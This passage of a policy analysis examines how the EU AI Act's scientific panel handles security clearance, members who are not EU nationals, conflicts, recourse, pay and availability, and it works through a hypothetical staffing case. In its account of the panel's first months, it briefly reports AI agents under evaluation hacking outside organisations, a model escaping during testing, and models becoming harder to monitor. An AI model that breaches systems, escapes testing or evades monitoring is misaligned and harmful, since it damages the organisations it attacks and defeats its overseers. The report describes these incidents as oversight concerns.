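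Delays in security clearance reduce the time a panel member has for classified work. If the Commission asked a member to apply for clearance in January 2027 and the investigation took nine months, the member could start that work in October 2027, with eight months of the term left. The AI Office must normally process an alert within two weeks, which is far too little time for a full investigation. It would be sensible to have a small group of volunteers vetted now, with at least three in each of the most sensitive subjects, even though some might never need the clearance.

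These rules may change under a proposed regulation on information security in all EU institutions. The Council of the EU lists drafts from June 2026, including a new article on managing classified meetings. The EU could use the regulation to state clearly how outside scientific advisers obtain access.

### Members who are not EU nationals

The Commission's list shows 13 panel members with a non-EU nationality, of whom one is Norwegian, one is Icelandic and 11 are from outside the EEA. The ordinary clearance procedure does not suit them, because it involves the Commission sending a staff member's questionnaire to that person's member state of nationality.

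Decision 2015/444 allows the Commission to share classified information with non-EU states. This normally requires a formal agreement on protecting the information or, usually for RESTRICTED material only, a simpler administrative arrangement. The Commission can also approve a one-off release in exceptional cases. But these provisions concern governments and international organisations, and none covers what an individual adviser from a non-EU country may read.

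One possible approach is to follow the Commission's rules on classified contracts, reproduced on the legal database lexaris.eu, which admit companies from a non-EU country only if that country has an agreement or arrangement of this kind with the EU. The EU has agreements with Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, but apparently not with China or Egypt. The same test would make 11 of the 13 members eligible for vetting, including both of the panel's known specialists in biological risk, who are Australian and Canadian.

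The other two members both work in Germany and may also be eligible for clearance under Decision 2015/444. The decision defines a clearance as a statement by "a Member State" after an investigation, and does not require the person to be a national of that state. Germany could therefore perhaps vet a foreign scientist who lives there, if German law allowed it, and the scientist could show the certificate at a classified meeting.

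Nationality is arguably relevant to security risk, but it is a crude measure of it. Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad through relatives at home, and investigators cannot verify someone's past in a country that refuses to cooperate. However, a German who spent ten years in Shanghai may be harder to investigate than a Chinese scientist who has lived in Germany since the age of 18. EU citizens can also be vulnerable because of debts or tempting job offers.

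Individual vetting deals with these differences better than a rule based on citizenship, but it should be used only for its intended purpose. Applicants to the call did not need EU citizenship, and Decision 2015/443 requires security measures to be proportionate. Excluding someone from a SECRET briefing because no authority can vet them may be proportionate, but excluding them from unclassified work on benchmarks would be much harder to defend.

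### Published names and biographies

The transparency rules in Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation create a security risk. A hostile intelligence service can use members' published CVs and declarations of interests to learn who advises on dangerous models, where they work, who funds their research and whether their close relatives have interests in AI. The declarations are kept out of search results, but the service can still read them on the Commission's website.

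Hiding the members' identities would be worse, because ICCL and other critics could not check a secret panel for conflicts of interest, and providers would have good reason to distrust it. Most members are also well known in their field, so a spy could guess many of the names anyway.

The Commission has more freedom over individual tasks, because Article 12 does not require it to name the rapporteur and contributors while they are working. On a sensitive task, it could withhold the names until the team no longer had access to the provider's documents, and then publish them. This would protect the team when it was most exposed and still let outsiders check for conflicts later.

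Members could also use help recognising pressure. Decision 2015/444 requires people with access to classified information to receive regular briefings on threats and to report suspicious approaches immediately. Extending both requirements to the whole panel would cost little. For example, a researcher should know whom to contact if a generous invitation to speak abroad is followed by questions about a model under investigation.

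### When the Commission passes over an expert

Suppose a member publicly accuses the AI Office of being too slow to act against a provider, then volunteers for a task about that provider. Suppose also that the Commission appoints someone else and records "security concerns" as the reason. The member would know only that another person got the work. Nothing published so far suggests that the Commission has done this, but the Implementing Regulation would make it hard to detect.

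The table shows how an expert's position depends on the kind of refusal. The rows on clearance are based on the assumption that the Commission would treat panel members like its staff.

| Decision | Duty to explain | What the expert can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission appoints another member to a task | None stated | Ask the Chair or the Commission for an explanation |
| The AI Office finds a request for a provider's documents unnecessary or disproportionate | Must give the panel its reasons | Submit a better request |
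| The AI Office refuses a rapporteur access on security grounds | None stated | Propose better safeguards |
| The Commission refuses authorisation after an unfavourable national investigation | Must notify the person, but national law may limit the details | Ask for a hearing, and use any appeal available under national law |
| The Commission withdraws an authorisation | Must notify the person and give reasons "where appropriate" | Ask for a hearing |

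Decision 2015/443 might fill the first gap. It requires the Commission to tell people why it is taking a security measure against them, either in advance or, if that would make the measure less effective, afterwards. But the Decision applies only to measures that the Commission takes under it. The Commission could reply that it chose the team under the Implementing Regulation and took no security measure. That reply would be weaker if the Commission had chosen the team after a background check under the Decision.

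Consulting the Chair is only a partial safeguard, because the Implementing Regulation does not require the Chair to be told the reasons for rejecting a volunteer. If the reasons were classified, the Chair might lack the clearance to hear them. A rejected member could still begin preparing an alert, but without a rapporteur's powers.

An excluded expert could use EU data protection law to request the information the Commission holds about them and to correct mistakes. If the Commission mishandled the information, the expert could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor. This would help someone officials had confused with another person of the same name, but not someone who was excluded unfairly even though their file was accurate. The European Ombudsman can examine unfair treatment more generally, but cannot force the Commission to change its decision.

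The EU's courts can annul Commission decisions, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. To challenge a decision, an expert would first have to show that it changed their legal position. This should be fairly easy for an expert dismissed from the panel but difficult for one passed over for an assignment, because no member has a right to any particular task and the task would probably be over before the court ruled.

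An internal rule would therefore help more than a lawsuit. The Commission could require its security authority, which is separate from the AI Office, to confirm any security objection to a member. The member would learn that security was the reason and, where possible, whether the problem was a missing clearance, poor handling of documents or a risk of outside pressure. The AI Office could still choose another expert for ordinary reasons, but it could no longer cite security to remove a critic without that confirmation.

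## Availability, and how the four criteria narrow the choice for one task

Panel members have jobs elsewhere, so a specialist with no conflict of interest and the right clearance may still be too busy to take on a task. The Implementing Regulation makes availability a criterion for assignments but does not define it. In practice, availability depends on how much work the panel involves, what the Commission pays, and whether members' employers will give them the time.

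### What members have to do

In its call, the European Commission expects every member to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them, comment on documents, and answer messages from the Chair and the Secretariat. Members normally do all of this in English. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel* described the work to potential applicants as not full-time, with periodic tasks that have deadlines.

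A member with an assignment must also put in the effort the work requires and meet the deadlines in the panel's rules of procedure. Neither the call nor the Implementing Regulation estimates how many days a task might take. Members may not delegate, so a professor who runs short of time cannot pass a rapporteur's report to a doctoral student.

The European Commission must consult members before it assigns them, so they can say if they are too busy. If a member has to stop partway through, the Commission's Implementing Regulation requires it to choose a replacement from the panel using the same criteria. The replacement then has to catch up on everything the team has read.

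A member who stops taking part is a harder problem, because the Implementing Regulation does not list neglecting the work as a ground for dismissal. The call allows the dismissal of members "no longer capable of contributing effectively", but it is a weaker legal basis. An absent member still counts among the 60 in a vote on an alert, so ten absences make it as hard to reach 31 votes as ten abstentions do.

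Availability matters after a vote too. The AI Office can ask the member who sent an alert for more information, and it does not have to treat the alert as complete until it gets an answer. A rapporteur who is away could therefore delay an alert that the panel has already approved.

### What the Commission pays

The Commission pays members only for serving as rapporteur or contributor on tasks that the AI Office has requested. The table shows how this rule applies to the panel's main activities, though the entries for national authorities and for measures after an alert are interpretations.

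| Work | Fee |
|---|---|
| Preparing for and attending meetings | None |
| Commenting and voting on colleagues' drafts | None |
| Serving on a team for a task requested by the AI Office | Yes |
| Advising the Commission on measures after an alert | Probably, because the Secretariat appoints the team |
| Helping a national authority | Unclear, because the AI Office approves the request but does not make it |
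| Preparing an alert on members' own initiative | None |

The Commission also reimburses travel and, where the Secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence, as far as its budget allows.

The call does not give a daily rate or limit the number of paid days. The Implementing Regulation says pay should be "adequate" and refers to Article 237 of *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which sets the EU's general financial rules. Under that article, outside experts receive a fixed amount announced in advance, and the call that recruits them must state the conditions of pay. The panel's call says only that the Commission will pay according to its "provisions in force".

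The most likely rate for panel experts is €450 a day. CINEA, an EU agency that also hires people under Article 237, gives that as the maximum in *Experts*. The European Commission's *Contracts*, its guidance for experts who mostly evaluate and monitor EU-funded projects, gives the same rate, plus €113 a day and €168 a night when they travel. Neither source mentions the panel, so its terms could be different.

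There may also be a cap on members' fees. The European Commission limits such experts to €90,000 over four calendar years, or 200 days at €450 a day. If the cap covers the panel, it could restrict members who do other work for the EU. Someone who had already earned €80,000 from assessing research proposals could accept only about 22 more paid days. Most members would probably never come near the limit, because the Commission says evaluating and monitoring projects usually takes experts at most 15 days a year.

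Other EU committees pay their members to attend. The European Commission (2010) set a fee of €385 for each day a member attended in person for the scientific committees that advise it on health, consumer safety and the environment. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514* (2024) still supports a special allowance for these members on top of their expenses, on the ground that their work is essential to EU policy. The same argument could be made for a panel that watches for dangerous AI models.

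The pay rule has its oddest effect on alerts, because members are not paid for work they start themselves, even though the panel is most independent of the Commission when it acts on its own initiative. If three members each spent ten days preparing an alert, they would earn nothing, whereas they would earn €13,500 between them, at €450 a day each, if the AI Office had asked them to study the same model.

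Without the restriction, members could create paid work for themselves. The Commission could also prevent this by paying for an alert only after a third of the members had approved an outline of it. The panel already needs that level of support to request a provider's documents.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

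The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, after these first demands and before a further round of questions to the two companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, took part. Panel members contributed to the new round of questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked in that round about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

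Members met in person for the first time on 23 November, although some joined online. The European Commission reports that the AI Office spent the morning explaining its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it needs scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their first projects in five areas, including cyber risk and loss of control.

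The Commission does not mention a finished opinion or an alert in its accounts of these meetings. After almost six months, the panel had helped with urgent questions but was still planning its longer projects. It is therefore too early to tell how long a typical task takes or how often members turn one down.

The AI Office has few people of its own for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. The panel can give the unit knowledge it lacks, but not much extra working time. If each of the 60 experts gave 15 days a year, their 900 days would equal the work of about four full-time officials. At 50 days each, the total would equal the work of about 14. Officials also have to brief the experts, obtain documents for them and check their conclusions.

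Some members of the EU panel have demanding roles elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief assessed how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026). Bengio also addressed the UN Security Council that week (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The EU panel's special meeting was less than three weeks later.

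Such an overlap can save time, because someone who has already studied an incident needs less preparation. But if Bengio were rapporteur on a task about OpenAI, he would have to keep what he read in the company's documents out of the UN panel's reports. OpenAI might also object that he had already reached a view on the case.

The Chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is also getting busier. He took part in an Advisory Forum session on 16 November and, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), briefed the member states' representatives on the AI Board two days later. The panel met the following Monday. The Implementing Regulation provides no fee for chairing, so the Commission relies on his employer or his free time for much of this work.

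### Who can afford to serve

A senior academic with a permanent post can probably fit in a few unpaid meetings a year, and many universities value such public service. The difficulty is timing, since a professor may have weeks free in July and none during the exam season, whatever the Commission pays.

Staff of well-funded non-profits may find it easiest to serve, because their employers can treat the panel's work as part of the organisation's mission. CAIS said roughly this about Mantas Mazeika's appointment. The employer, and indirectly its donors, pay for time that the Commission does not. If officials favour people only because they are available, they may choose those whose employers have the strongest interest in the outcome.

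Junior researchers are in a weaker position, although Zenner wanted more of them. A fee of €450 a day may attract someone on a postdoctoral salary, but it does not cover meetings, and a confidential report adds little to a list of publications. Someone whose contract ends next year may sensibly write a paper instead.

Members in small countries may have less time because their governments, universities and newspapers all consult the same few specialists. Members who live far from Brussels also spend more time travelling. A one-day meeting there might take two or three days for someone in Cyprus but only one for someone in Leuven. Joining online removes most of that difference, except when the documents are classified.

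There is little evidence on how often experts refuse this kind of work. The FDA's 2007 search for replacement committee members did not include asking the candidates whether they would serve. EFSA's growing number of candidates is more encouraging, since its panels are also demanding. But an expert may gladly join a panel and still turn down many of its tasks.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, the AI Office wants advice on how much a provider's new model would help people carry out cyberattacks. It needs three experts within a month, and some of the evidence is classified.

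| Check | Members removed | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| On the panel | None | 60 |
| Knows how AI models can assist cyberattacks | 51 | 9 |
| Has no significant tie to the provider | 3 | 6 |
| Is free this month | 2 | 4 |
| Has clearance, or can get it in time | 2 | 2 |

Two people remain for three places. Of the nine specialists, a third had ties, a third of the rest were busy, and half of those still left lacked clearance. None of these last three checks was especially strict, but together they removed seven people.

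If those proportions were typical, each specialist would have a two-in-nine chance of passing all three checks. If the chances were also independent, a pool of nine would supply a full team 32 percent of the time. To be at least 90 percent sure of a full team, the Commission would need 23 specialists in this subject, more than a third of the panel.

The order of the checks does not change who is left, but it can hide why the others were excluded. A member who has a tie to the provider and is also too busy drops out at the second check, so the third is never run. If an official later decided to overlook the tie, the member would still be too busy. It is better to run every check on all nine members, because relaxing one criterion brings back only those who failed no other. In this example, each of the seven excluded members failed only one.

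Assigning the task to the two remaining members would also make the shortage worse, because they would be busy when the next question about cyberattacks arrives.

### What each remedy costs

The Commission could go ahead with two people. This is probably lawful for advice to the AI Office, because a team of three is optional there, but it would not be lawful for a request from a national authority. If the two disagreed, there would be no majority, and if one fell ill, nobody would be left to check the other's work.

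Relaxing the test for ties to the provider would make up to three excluded specialists eligible. Suppose one owns shares in the provider, another was its paid consultant last year, and the third works at a university where a different department has a grant from the provider. The third is clearly the best choice, and would be safer as a contributor than as rapporteur. The provider could still raise the grant in court, and the Commission would have to explain why it did not matter.

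Relaxing the expertise criterion opens the task to the other 51 members. One of them might have sectoral expertise in electricity networks and could help judge how much damage an attack would do, but not whether the provider had tested its model properly. This choice works well if the AI Office mainly wants to know about consequences, but badly if it doubts the provider's tests.

Busy members who cannot spare 15 days might manage three, which is enough to review a draft by the two available specialists. The team would gain a third opinion, but the reviewer would not investigate and would see only the evidence that the specialists chose to include. Strictly, a reviewer who needed to read the provider's documents would have to be a contributor.

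Officials cannot waive a clearance in the same way, but they can split the task. Suppose only one of five important documents is classified. The two cleared members could work with a specialist who lacks clearance to write the main advice from the other four, then cover the fifth in a separate annex. The specialist would have to sign the main advice without knowing whether the annex undermined it.

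A hearing would let the team question outside specialists. The two members on the team would need a third member's support to request one, and the Secretariat would have to agree. Because the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, a hearing suits a general question, such as how well a standard test predicts real attacks, but not discussion of an unpublished weakness in the provider's model. The outside specialists also could not read the provider's documents.

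Waiting may be the best way to get a full team, but how much harm it does depends on the model. If one of the busy members becomes free in six weeks and the provider does not plan to release the model for three months, the delay does little harm. But if millions of people already use the model, criminals have six more weeks to exploit it. The two available members could start at once and let the third join later, though by then the two would have made most of the decisions about what to investigate.

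The AI Office could also use its own evaluation unit instead of the panel. This might be quickest if the unit has the right people, but the Office would lose the independent opinion it wanted.

For this task, starting with two members and adding a third after six weeks looks better than appointing the shareholder or the former consultant. But if one of the two withdrew in the first week, the Commission would have to look for a replacement among members it had already ruled out, even if the reserve list contained an ideal candidate. Vetting the specialists before the task arose would have helped more than any of these remedies, because it would have made four people available for the three places.
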